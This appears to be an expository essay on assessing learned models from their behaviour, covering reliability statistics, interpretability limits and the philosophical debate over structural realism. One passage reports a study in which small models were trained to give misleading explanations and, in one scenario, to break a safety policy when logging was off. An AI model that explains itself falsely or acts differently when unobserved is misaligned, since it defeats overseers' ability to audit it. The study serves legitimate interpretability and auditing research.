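# Assessing the reliability of a learned model from its relations, predictions and recommended actions

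## Judging a model without reading its internal categories

A learned model is a computer system whose mapping from inputs to outputs comes from fitting to data rather than from rules written by hand. To build a spam filter, for example, developers collect emails that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam", and a training procedure searches a large family of mathematical functions for one that reproduces the labels. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, define the accuracy of such a function as the probability that it gives the right label to a new email drawn at random from the same source. Developers estimate that probability by holding some labelled emails back from training and measuring the fraction that the finished filter gets right.

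People can find out whether a learned model is dependable in use by looking inside it to work out how it arrives at its outputs, or by testing how those outputs relate to one another and to the world. The second method matters because the inside of a model is often very hard to read.

### Why internal categories can be hard to name

Most current learned models are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic steps governed by numbers called weights, which training adjusts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe networks as grown rather than built, because nobody plans how a network should do its task and its makers typically do not know how it does it. They can look up every weight and compute every intermediate step exactly, but they lack an account of the network at a level that a person could use.

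As an input passes through a network, each stage turns it into a new list of numbers, called activations. An internal category is a distinction the model draws with these numbers, and it may or may not match a human concept. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) points out that a network with $N$ possible internal states has $2^N$ possible ways of separating some states from the rest, so ten states already allow 1,024. Nearly all of these divisions are arbitrary and play no part in how the model works. The paper counts a division as a representation only if it tracks some regularity across many contexts and reproducibly helps produce the output, and internal categories are divisions of this kind.

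Some of a model's internal categories have familiar names. For example, researchers have found a pattern of activations that goes with a chatbot refusing a request. Many other categories are hard to name, partly because a network can spread one distinction across many activations and reuse those activations for other distinctions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls the interpretation of networks with billions of parameters an unsolved problem. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that turns the activations of Claude models into English sentences, but the sentences sometimes include details that were not in the text the model had processed. Another tool, from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), identifies activity linked to particular words. That activity makes up less than a tenth of the total, and the tool can only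 find concepts that fit into a single token, the word or word fragment that a language model handles as one unit.

Another difficulty is that human language may have no word for a model's category. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, picture human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping sets. Their example from the machine-only part is the 37th move of the second game that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, won against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and whatever general pattern on the board lay behind it still has no human name. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* describes networks that predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task generally thought impossible for human experts, but identifies no specific image feature that could explain the networks' performance.

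A model's concepts are probably more foreign in some subjects than in others. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that even a very advanced system would probably keep something like our notion of a dog, since there may be no better way to recognise dogs than by the features people already use. The essay suggests that its concepts in physics and mathematics would probably be much stranger, because people keep replacing their own concepts in those fields with better ones.

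More than one set of categories can describe even a simple physical system well. The state of a system is everything about its past that matters for what can happen next. We usually describe a swinging pendulum's state by the angle of its arm and how fast that angle changes. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) note in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* that kinetic and potential energy could also be used, though the energies don't show which side the arm is on or which way it is moving. The same team trained a network on raw video of a double pendulum, one arm hanging from another, whose state takes four numbers to describe. According to Columbia Engineering (2022), two of the four variables the network learned corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms. The researchers could not match the other two to anything they tried, including velocities, energies and various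 combinations. When they restarted the program, it produced four variables again, but different ones.

### A greenhouse model with an unnamed variable

An invented example shows how much one can still ask about such a model. A tomato grower has a learned model that forecasts the weekly harvest from the heating. The training data are the grower's records from April to September. Inside the model, a single quantity $Z$ carries the whole influence of heating on harvest. The grower has compared $Z$ with air temperature, leaf temperature, humidity and every blend of them that came to mind, and nothing fits. What the grower can write down is how $Z$ depends on other things:

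$$Z_t = 0.5\,Z_{t-1} + 0.5\,H_t, \qquad Y_t = 40 + 3\,Z_t$$

Here $H_t$ is the heating in week $t$, in kilowatts, and $Y_t$ is the harvest in kilograms. Each week, $Z$ is the average of its previous value and the current heating. If the heating stays at 10 kilowatts, $Z$ settles at 10 and the harvest at 70 kilograms.

This pattern, in which heating affects $Z$ and $Z$ affects yield, is the model's relational structure, meaning the dependences it posits among quantities, whatever those quantities are. These relations alone leave much about $Z$ open, since multiplying $Z$ by ten throughout and adjusting the other numbers to match would give exactly the same forecasts. But the structure also has anchors, or points that tie it to the world, because the grower can set the heating and weigh the tomatoes.

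Engineers face real versions of this problem. *Discovering Latent Response Laws in Forced Physical Systems* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns hidden variables, and equations for them, in systems that respond to an outside input. The hidden variables may be stretched, shifted or mixed versions of the physical ones, and it is impossible to tell from the data which version is the "real" one. So where nobody knows the true equations, Zhu and colleagues judge the model mainly by whether it predicts the system's full response to inputs chosen in advance. One of their cases, a simulated thin plate with two heaters and temperature readings at 100 points, is close to the greenhouse. The model receives the readings up to a starting moment, and after that only a heater schedule that was not used in training. It then has to forecast all 100 temperatures over 500 time steps.

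### Four checks on the greenhouse model

The obvious test of the grower's model is to hold back some of the summer records and see how well it forecasts them. This test is necessary, but test data from the same source as the training data may not show why the model predicts well. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* explains that a model may predict accurately because it has captured a real causal structure, picked up a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or exploited an accident of its training data. Four other kinds of check can help distinguish these cases, and the grower can run all of them without knowing what $Z$ is.

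The easiest way to judge a model is a consistency check, which tests whether its answers to related questions fit together as logic, probability or a known symmetry requires. Suppose a model forecasts a grower's tomato harvest for each of the next four weeks and for the four weeks together. If it gives 70 kilograms for each week and 330 for the total, the grower knows before the harvest that at least one of the five figures is wrong, but not which one. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives an example from football. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, then to be consistent it must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, whatever the results turn out to be.

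A model can also be judged by its derived predictions, which are testable claims that follow from what it has learned but were not its training target. The boiler ran in every week of the grower's records, so the model was not fitted to a breakdown, but its equations imply what one would do. If the boiler is off for one week, $Z$ drops from 10 to 5 and the harvest from 70 to 55 kilograms. With the boiler back on, the next two harvests are 62.5 and about 66 kilograms, and the grower loses about 30 kilograms in total before the crop recovers. If a real breakdown reduced the harvest for only one week, the part of the model that carries $Z$ over from week to week would be wrong, whatever $Z$ might be.

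The grower will also want to know whether turning up the heating does what the model implies. Past records may not show this, because observing that the heating stood at 12 kilowatts is different from intervening to set it there. Perhaps the grower has tended to turn up the heating in weeks when the plants already looked vigorous. Strong heating would then go with heavy harvests in the records even if the heating contributed nothing, and a model fitted to those records could make good forecasts and still give worthless advice. According to the equations, a move from 10 to 12 kilowatts raises the harvest to 73 kilograms in the first week, 74.5 in the second, and eventually 76. To check this, the grower has to turn up the heating and weigh the crop, preferably in weeks chosen at random so that the look of the plants doesn't influence the choice.

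All of this might hold in June and fail in December. A condition is a setting in which someone uses the model: a season in this case, and elsewhere a place, a population, a way of wording a question or a test environment. A difference between the data on which people trained or tested a model and the data it meets in use is a distribution shift. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, sorts such shifts by what changes, and winter in the greenhouse could bring every kind:

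- In a covariate shift the inputs change. On cold nights the heating runs at 20 kilowatts, a level that the summer records never reached, though warmth helps the plants just as it did before.
- In a label shift the mix of outcomes changes. Poor harvests become common, while the weeks that produce them look much like the poor weeks of summer.
- In a concept shift the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. The days are now so short that the plants cannot make use of the warmth, and the heating that brought 76 kilograms in June brings 50.

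The last of these does the most damage, because it breaks the link between $Z$ and yield itself.

For many models, the list of conditions is much longer than a list of seasons. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that regulators insist on a clear statement of where a system's test results are meant to hold (for which users and tasks, in which languages, through which interface, with which tools and for which version of the model) and on evidence that the tests bear on those uses. This is especially difficult for a chatbot because what its users type next depends on their own choices and on the chatbot's earlier replies. Future conversations may therefore not follow a probability distribution specified in advance.

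### What the approach leaves out, and when it is useful

None of these checks involves reading a model's weights or activations to name its concepts. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish between locating an internal category, well enough to measure it and switch it on and off, and saying what it means. The grower's checks do not require saying what a category means, and most do not require locating it. Some benchmarks rest on the same principle. *WorldTest*, a framework from *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), lets an AI agent explore an environment without any reward and then sets it a task in an altered version of that environment. The score depends on what the agent does there, and the agent may store what it has learned in any form. Philosophers and machine learning researchers disagree about whether such outside evidence can ever be enough.

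The approach is most useful when ground truth, the correct answer known independently of the model, is hard to obtain. In the greenhouse, ground truth is the reading on the scales, which arrives a week after the forecast. Elsewhere it may take years, or never arrive. *From Checker to Forecaster* (2026), which deals with scoring strategies written by AI models, describes ground truth that is delayed, censored or private. Ground truth is censored when something prevents anyone from seeing the outcome. For example, Fluri and colleagues note that nobody can verify a prediction that a suspect will reoffend if the suspect is in jail.

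Sometimes a correct answer exists but the people judging the model cannot recognise it. Chess engines play far better than any person, so although anyone can see which side won a game, no human expert can reliably grade the engine's individual moves. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the same difficulty in tasks that draw on several fields, because even the best experts each know only one narrow area and cannot judge the whole answer.

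The remaining case is foreign concepts. Even a perfect reading tool might have been unable to name the two unmatched variables of the double pendulum. The Columbia researchers were still confident that the set of variables was valid because the program made good predictions.

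## What it means to call a model reliable

The tomato grower who asks whether the greenhouse model is reliable wants to know how often its forecasts will be good enough in the weeks when somebody uses them. A model's reliability is the probability that it gives an acceptable answer to a case drawn from the conditions it will meet in use, and its failure rate is the probability that it does not. A good record is evidence of reliability, but it isn't the same thing. Durán argues in *Beyond Transparency* (2026) that a reliable system has a propensity to give correct outputs "across an appropriate range of cases", including cases that nobody has tried yet.

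To put a number on this, someone has to decide what counts as a failure and which conditions count. Software engineers write the conditions down in an operational profile, which lists them along with how often each will occur. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, describes it as a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". If a share $w_c$ of the use falls in condition $c$, and the model fails there with probability $p_c$, its overall failure rate is

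$$p = \sum_c w_c\,p_c$$

Suppose the grower counts a forecast as a failure when it misses the harvest by more than 10 kilograms, and the model fails in 2% of summer weeks and 30% of winter weeks. The failure rate is then 2% for a grower who heats only in summer, but 16% for a neighbour who runs the same model all year, with half the weeks in each season. Without a profile, the model has no single failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make the same point about conventional software. An operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and they knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

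### Accuracy, validity and robustness

Accuracy on a test set is a fair estimate of reliability only if the test data resemble the operational profile and the developers have not used them to choose the model. Grote and colleagues point out that the usual statistical guarantee covers a single use of the test set. If developers look at the score, adjust the model and test again on the same data, the new score tends to be too high.

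In the measurement sciences, "reliable" means repeatable. A scale that shows 72 kilograms every time the grower weighs the same crate is reliable in this sense, even if the crate weighs 70. A measurement is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure.

Durán discusses a model whose results were repeatable but not valid. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photos to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals" by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, which Durán reads as about 95% of faces classified correctly. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had detected some real difference between the two sets of photos. When they changed the network's design and retrained it on the true labels,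 its accuracy was high again. But whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and there is no scientific basis for inferring it from a face, so even a repeatable result gave no reason to believe that a given stranger was a criminal.

Tests can lack validity too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of some popular benchmarks that test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Models could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences. Researchers later found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily use this shortcut, but a high score alone could not show whether a model had reasoned about the pair.

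Robustness is about change. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define it with four ingredients: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that someone might change, a domain of changes to consider, and a tolerance for how far the target may move. In symbols, a target $T$ is robust to a modifier $M$ if

$$d\big(T,\; T \mid do(M)=m\big) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \text{ in } D$$

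where $D$ is the domain, $\alpha$ is the tolerance, $d$ measures the distance between two values of the target, and $do(M)=m$ means that someone sets the modifier to $m$. Their running example is a network that diagnoses COVID-19 from X-rays. An auditor might take its accuracy as the target, the make of X-ray machine as the modifier, the machines in local hospitals as the domain, and three percentage points as the tolerance. If accuracy is 90% on the original machine and 84% on one of the others, the network is not robust in this domain.

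A network that performs worse on scans from one machine could still be reliable. If that machine takes one scan in a thousand, the drop hardly affects the overall failure rate, because reliability is an average weighted by use, whereas robustness has to hold for every change in the domain. The robustness formula would also count a network as robust if it were equally bad on every machine. Freiesleben and Grote avoid this result by making good performance under training conditions a precondition for robustness.

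### How many trials support how strong a claim

Suppose a model fails on each case with the same probability $p$, independently of the other cases. The chance that it gets through $n$ cases without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

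If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most one in a thousand. A bound of one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a run this long without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. With one failure in $n$ trials, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, which is about one in 630 for 3,000 trials.

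If all 26 of the grower's weekly forecasts over a summer are good, the model's failure rate could still be as high as about 11%. At one forecast a week, collecting 3,000 would take nearly 58 years.

The bound also applies only to the conditions that the tester sampled, and only if the tester sampled them in the proportions in which they will occur. If the tests leave out a condition that makes up 1% of the model's use, the model could fail there every time, and its overall failure rate could be 1% even after three million trials without a failure in the other conditions. The trials must also be independent, so rewording one question 3,000 times does not count as 3,000 trials.

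Some uses demand much lower failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for critical systems on civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. A system that just met it would run for about ten billion hours between failures. Testers with one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see one failure, and testers with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even the safety standard IEC 61508, which recommends statistical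 testing, acknowledges that such low failure rates are very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a clean run. If the tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate and the program then runs for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another $t$ hours is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

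After 1,000 hours without failing, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. To get the same chance for a billion more hours, the tester first needs a billion failure-free hours or strong prior grounds for confidence.

Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as a program improves, because the most frequent faults tend to show up first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. Retraining a learned model carries a similar risk, because it can change the model's answers to questions it used to get right.

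Where ground truth is scarce, the number of answers someone can check limits testing, even though a computer can run many learned models on test cases far faster than those cases arise in use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a month could meet their requirement after 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. They added that the tester must also find out whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. To use three million forecasts as evidence, the grower would need three million weighed harvests.

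### Can a model earn trust without transparency?

If testing can't support the strongest claims, people need other grounds for trusting a model, and knowledge of how it works is an obvious candidate. Durán's theory, computational reliabilism, denies that such knowledge is necessary. It adapts an idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, that what justifies a belief is the reliability of the process behind it. The argument runs as follows:

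1. A person is justified in believing a model's output if a reliable process produced it.
2. Indicators outside the model can show that the process is reliable.
3. So a person can be justified in believing the output without knowing how the model computed it.

Durán groups the indicators into three types. Some concern technical performance, such as error rates and tolerance of unfamiliar data. Others concern the science behind the system, including the concepts and theories its makers built into it. The rest are social, such as whether other researchers can replicate the results and how well the results fit with accepted findings. Durán compares this to trust in the microscope, which rests on the laws of optics, the skill of the observer and a scientific community able to judge what observers report. The face classifier did well on technical performance but had no science behind it, so it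 is unreliable under the theory.

The premise about reliable processes does not specify which cases to count. This week's harvest forecast is a summer forecast, but it may also be a heatwave forecast and a forecast for a week with the heating at 10 kilowatts, and the model may fail at a different rate in each class. Philosophers call this the generality problem. An operational profile solves it for a grower deciding whether to adopt the model, but not for one deciding whether to believe this week's forecast.

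Grote and colleagues describe a proposal by the philosopher Buijsman to measure reliability over a local range of circumstances similar to the case at hand. The range must be wide enough that the link between the input and a correct answer is not accidental. Choosing it requires a measure of similarity, which is hard to define when nobody can name the model's categories. Freiesleben and Grote mention attacks in which noise too faint for people to see makes a network classify moles as malignant tumours with high confidence. Two images that look identical to a doctor may therefore differ greatly in how the network represents them.

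A failure rate also counts every failure equally. Durán acknowledges the philosopher Humphreys's point that serious errors can be too rare to affect the statistics. A greenhouse model that makes a prediction that is off by 15 kilograms once in a thousand weeks has the same failure rate as one that recommends turning off the heating during a frost once in a thousand weeks.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, think justification depends on the reliability of the whole process that ends in someone's belief, including the person, and that the theory therefore attaches reliability to the wrong thing. They imagine a robot's screen showing "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful, so the same output can be part of a reliable process for one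 person and an unreliable one for another. They also argue that the required success rate should rise with the moral stakes. Their main case is a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. The map works for radiation from solid objects, and an officer who does not know this could misread it in a contaminated laboratory.

This amendment seems right for any model that advises people, and it means that testing the model alone cannot show that its advice is reliable. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that in some high-stakes uses, even a reliable process does not morally justify the decision to use the model. On that view, people must also build sound human procedures around the model's outputs.

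The claim that outside indicators can establish reliability has weaknesses. One of Durán's indicators is a history of successful implementations, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a short history is weak evidence. If a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or six in seven after five successes. Grote and colleagues add that indicators such as expert trust depend on a field having settled norms for using models, which the arrival of learned models often disrupts. Courts, for example, still have not agreed on how much weight a judge should give to an algorithm's estimate of risk. Grote and colleagues also report an objection from the philosopher Duede that bears on the microscope example. He argues that we can rely on an instrument because we can assess the procedure by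 which it works, which we cannot do with an opaque model.

Most users cannot weigh these indicators themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt propose that independent certifiers do it. The certifiers would receive a "construction model" listing the system's main parts, the crucial design choices and the problems its developers foresee. This list gives them some information about the system's internals, though much less than a full account of how the system reaches its outputs. Schmidt and Blatt therefore conclude that the theory cannot avoid transparency altogether.

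### What looking inside could add

Durán argues that transparency would not have justified the face classifier's outputs, because it is circular to justify an output by pointing to the functions that computed it. But inspection can still expose faults even when it can't justify a result, and Lee and colleagues base their case on this. A model can test well by using a brittle shortcut or a sound method, and someone who understood the mechanism could predict which models would fail later.

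One example comes from translation. A model translates the English sentence "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose all the doctors in its training data are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that drives the masculine wording might then respond to doctors or to men, and the data cannot show which. The two explanations predict different translations for a female doctor. An auditor could run this test without looking inside the model, but would first have to think of it, and interpreting the model's internals might suggest it before anyone had noticed the problem.

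The argument depends on interpretations good enough to make such predictions. Lee and colleagues require interpretations to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and find that none of four common families of methods currently meets all three standards. For example, they cite a refusal feature that researchers found with chat data but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much current tools help. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. Each input had ten named fields, and each rule was a decision tree, a branching series of questions about one to four of those fields. In one scenario, a model decided whether to violate a safety policy, and its rule might depend on whether logging was off and how high the risk was. A third of the models learned to explain their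 true rule, a third learned to give a confident explanation that cited irrelevant fields, and a third had no training in explanation.

A separate AI system was then given ten of a model's decisions, inferred a rule and predicted the model's answers to the other 90 inputs. In some runs it was also given the model's prompted explanation or the output of a tool that analyzes the model's internals. For comparison, the team ran a simple program that was given only the ten decisions but assumed that the rule was a decision tree. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for selected methods, with margins of error of about two points.

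| Information used | No explanation training | True explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Plus the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plus gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
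| Ten decisions, assuming a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. Otherwise, the useful tools were gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to each field, and relevance patching, a related method that scores each field's contribution. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into candidate concepts, and circuit tracing, which maps how internal parts feed one another, gave no reliable benefit. The analysis suggests that gradients helped because their scores reflected whether a field mattered to the decision, while most of the other readouts mainly reflected which field it was.

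Relevance patching helped most when few decisions were available. With three decisions, it added about ten percentage points over sampling alone, and the gap narrowed as the number of decisions grew. It was much better at identifying which fields mattered than at recovering the full rule. For rules that used four fields, every method in the main comparison got only 57 to 61% of predictions right, compared with about 50% for guessing.

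The experiment used a two-billion-parameter model and artificial rules over clearly labelled fields. Zhong and colleagues think real audits would be harder, since the features that matter may not appear as labelled inputs. But they picked the ten decisions at random, and an auditor who could choose which questions to ask might learn more from behaviour alone.

When explanations were misleading, the program that assumed a decision tree scored 78.5% without using the model's internals, while relevance patching, the best internal tool, scored 78.7%. Knowing the rule's form therefore helped about as much as using the best internal tool, but auditors of real models seldom know the form in advance.

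## How much relations alone can tell us

The tomato grower cannot name $Z$, the quantity that links heating to harvest in the greenhouse model, but can write down its relations to heating and harvest. Philosophers have disagreed for almost a century about how much such relations teach us about the world if we don't know what things they relate.

Their debate uses an exact notion of structure. Two systems have the same structure, or are isomorphic, if their members can be paired one to one so that a relation holds between members of one system exactly when the matching relation holds between their partners in the other. The mathematician Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, gives the example of a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and join two dots with a line when those people are acquainted, the drawing has the same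 structure as the group, although dots and lines are nothing like people and acquaintance. If each of four people knows exactly two of the others, the lines form a ring, as they would for four towns on a circular bus route.

### Structural realism and the Ramsey sentence

Newman was responding to Bertrand Russell, who argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know the structure of the world beyond our perceptions but nothing else about it. Views of this kind are now called structural realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), John Worrall introduced the current version in 1989 to explain how a theory can predict well and still be wrong about what exists. In the nineteenth century, Fresnel treated light as waves in a solid ether. Maxwell's theory replaced the ether with the electromagnetic field but kept much of the mathematical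 form of Fresnel's theory. Chemists who believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston already classed burning and breathing as the same kind of process. Lavoisier's theory dropped phlogiston and kept the classification. A learned model might likewise get the relations right even if nobody has a correct account of the things related.

To isolate the structural part of a theory, philosophers use a device invented by Frank Ramsey. Write the theory as $\Theta(O, X)$, where $O$ is the list of its terms for things we can observe and $X$ is the list of its theoretical terms. Its Ramsey sentence replaces each theoretical term with a variable and asserts only that something fills the role:

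$$\exists x\;\Theta(O, x)$$

In the greenhouse, heating and harvest are observable and $Z$ is theoretical, so the Ramsey sentence is "There is some quantity $z$ such that each week $z$ is the average of its previous value and the heating, and the harvest is 40 plus three times $z$." It contains everything the grower knows about $Z$.

### Newman's objection

Newman argued that Russell's view leaves us with almost no knowledge of the world beyond our perceptions:

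1. According to Russell, all we know about the unperceived world is that some relation $R$ gives its events a certain structure $W$.
2. We know nothing about $R$ except that it exists and produces $W$.
3. For any collection with the right number of members, there is some relation among them that produces $W$.
4. So it is true that some relation gives the world's events the structure $W$ as long as there are the right number of events.
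5. So if Russell is right, we can discover nothing about the unperceived world except how many things it contains.

The third premise is the surprising one, and it is a theorem of logic. Let $W$ be the structure that "less than" gives the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. Pair a spade with 1, a bucket with 2, a glove with 3 and a seed with 4, and let $R$ hold between two of the objects whenever "less than" holds between their numbers. $R$ then consists of six pairs (spade and bucket, spade and glove, and so on) and puts the four objects in order. *Is Structure Not Enough?* (Votsis, 2003) gives a general proof that works the same way, by copying relations from one set to another along a pairing.

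The example would work with any objects in place of the spade and the seed. In Russell's logic any set of pairs counts as a relation, so four objects have 65,536 two-place relations among them, of which 24 are orderings like $R$. So if someone tells us that some relation puts four hidden objects in order, we learn only that there are four objects. But if they tell us that "heavier than" puts them in order, we learn that no two weigh the same, which we could disprove with a pair of scales.

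Newman concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, and suggested the relation of being close together in space and time. Votsis reports that Russell wrote to Newman admitting the mistake and later gave up the pure form of the view. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, disputes the usual reading of that letter and argues that the published text is missing a crucial "not".

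### Replies to the objection

Newman's argument is weaker if some terms keep their ordinary meaning. Ketland (2013), in *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, calls it a mistake to think that we can learn only how many things there are from a Ramsey sentence. When the observational terms stay fixed, the sentence is true exactly when some arrangement of the right number of unobservable things fits the theory and agrees with all the observable facts.

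The greenhouse model shows what remains. Solving $Y_t = 40 + 3\,Z_t$ for $Z_t$ and substituting the result into the other equation gives

$$Y_t = 20 + 0.5\,Y_{t-1} + 1.5\,H_t$$

This equation no longer contains $Z$. If the heating and the harvest obey it, a suitable $z$ always exists, namely $(Y_t - 40)/3$. The Ramsey sentence is therefore equivalent to a claim about heating and harvest alone, and that claim could be false. For example, if the harvest was 60 kilograms last week and the heating is at 10 kilowatts this week, the claim is false unless this week's harvest is 65 kilograms.

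This result is unwelcome to a realist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Demopoulos and Friedman concluded in 1985 that, on Russell's view, all theories with the same observable consequences are equally true. Ketland adds that structural realism then hardly differs from constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's view that accepting a theory means believing only that it is right about what we can observe. A grower who wants good forecasts can accept this, because the model's reliability depends on its answers, not on what $Z$ is. But to be right about everything observable, the model must also be right about winter weeks that nobody has recorded.

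Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Newman. On the first, our knowledge is a Ramsey sentence in which variables replace all the non-logical terms, including the observational ones, and Newman is right that it amounts to a claim about how many things there are. On the second, we know the structure of the relations between things but not which things they are. Such knowledge is far from trivial. We might know that "heavier than" ranks the four objects without ties, but not know which is the heaviest. However, this example is informative because it names a relation we can test.

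Votsis defends structural knowledge by pointing to how we get it. Arithmetic alone shows that 133 and 123 make 256, but someone who counts piles of 133 and 123 objects and finds 256 in total has still learned something about those objects. Similarly, set theory guarantees that for any given structure, some relation has it, but scientists discover by observation which structure the relations between observable things have. They then infer that the unobservable causes share that structure.

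Peter Ainsworth objected that confirming a trivial claim by experiment does not make it important. Discovering by observation that eggs are eggs, for example, would teach us nothing. Bueno and Meier (2019), in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, answer that a structure found by observation depends on how the world is, unlike "eggs are eggs", which is true regardless. Votsis seems right that such structures are informative, but he concedes that merely saying that some relation has a given structure is not informative. The information comes from the counting or measuring. He also accepts that observation and structure together never single out one interpretation of a theory, though they rule many out.

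Another reply is to restrict which relations count. The ordering of the spade, bucket, glove and seed looks like a cheat because $R$ is just a list of pairs. Newman called such relations "fictitious" and considered whether a structural realist could insist on real ones. He thought this would not help, because once objects have names, it is easy to find a relation that is more than a list. His example has four events called $a$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and a structure that links $a$ to each of the others, with no other links. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" has this structure. It is real but trivial, so the realist might ask for an important relation. Newman replied that we cannot compare the importance of relations if all we know about them is which things they connect.

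Later philosophers tried to specify which relations should count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Melia and Saatsi proposed using notions such as naturalness and causal significance, and Demopoulos objected that theories can make significant claims even about relations that are not natural. Melia and Saatsi preferred to add phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to a theory's language rather than limit the relations it covers. Yudell (2010) argues in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism* that their solution still requires limiting the relations.

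Bueno and Meier draw on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who required "founded" relations, meaning real physical relations that people can experience. They also argue that a relation is more than the set of pairs it connects. "Is taller than" and "is neither shorter than nor the same height as" connect the same pairs of people, but Bueno and Meier count them as different relations.

For a learned model, experienceable relations are more useful than natural ones. Anyone can weigh a crate of tomatoes, but judging whether $Z$ is a natural quantity requires some idea of what $Z$ is. Bueno and Meier accept that their solution gives up pure structuralism, and Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, notes a common complaint that replies to Newman "give up the spirit" of structural realism. This is a problem for philosophers who want to defend pure structuralism, but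 someone testing a model has no reason to defend it.

### Nomological networks

Psychologists had a similar problem with constructs such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly and which have no agreed definition to test a questionnaire against. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed explaining what a construct is by stating the laws in which it occurs. They called the whole system of laws a nomological network. Its laws may connect observable quantities with each other, constructs with observable quantities, or constructs with other constructs. They considered a construct scientifically admissible only if at least some laws in its network involve observables. This condition protects a network from the pure form of Newman's objection.

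Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, so the psychologist looks for more correlations. Scores correlate 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair their thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. The scores are almost uncorrelated with social class or career aims. Anxiety would explain this pattern, unlike ambition.

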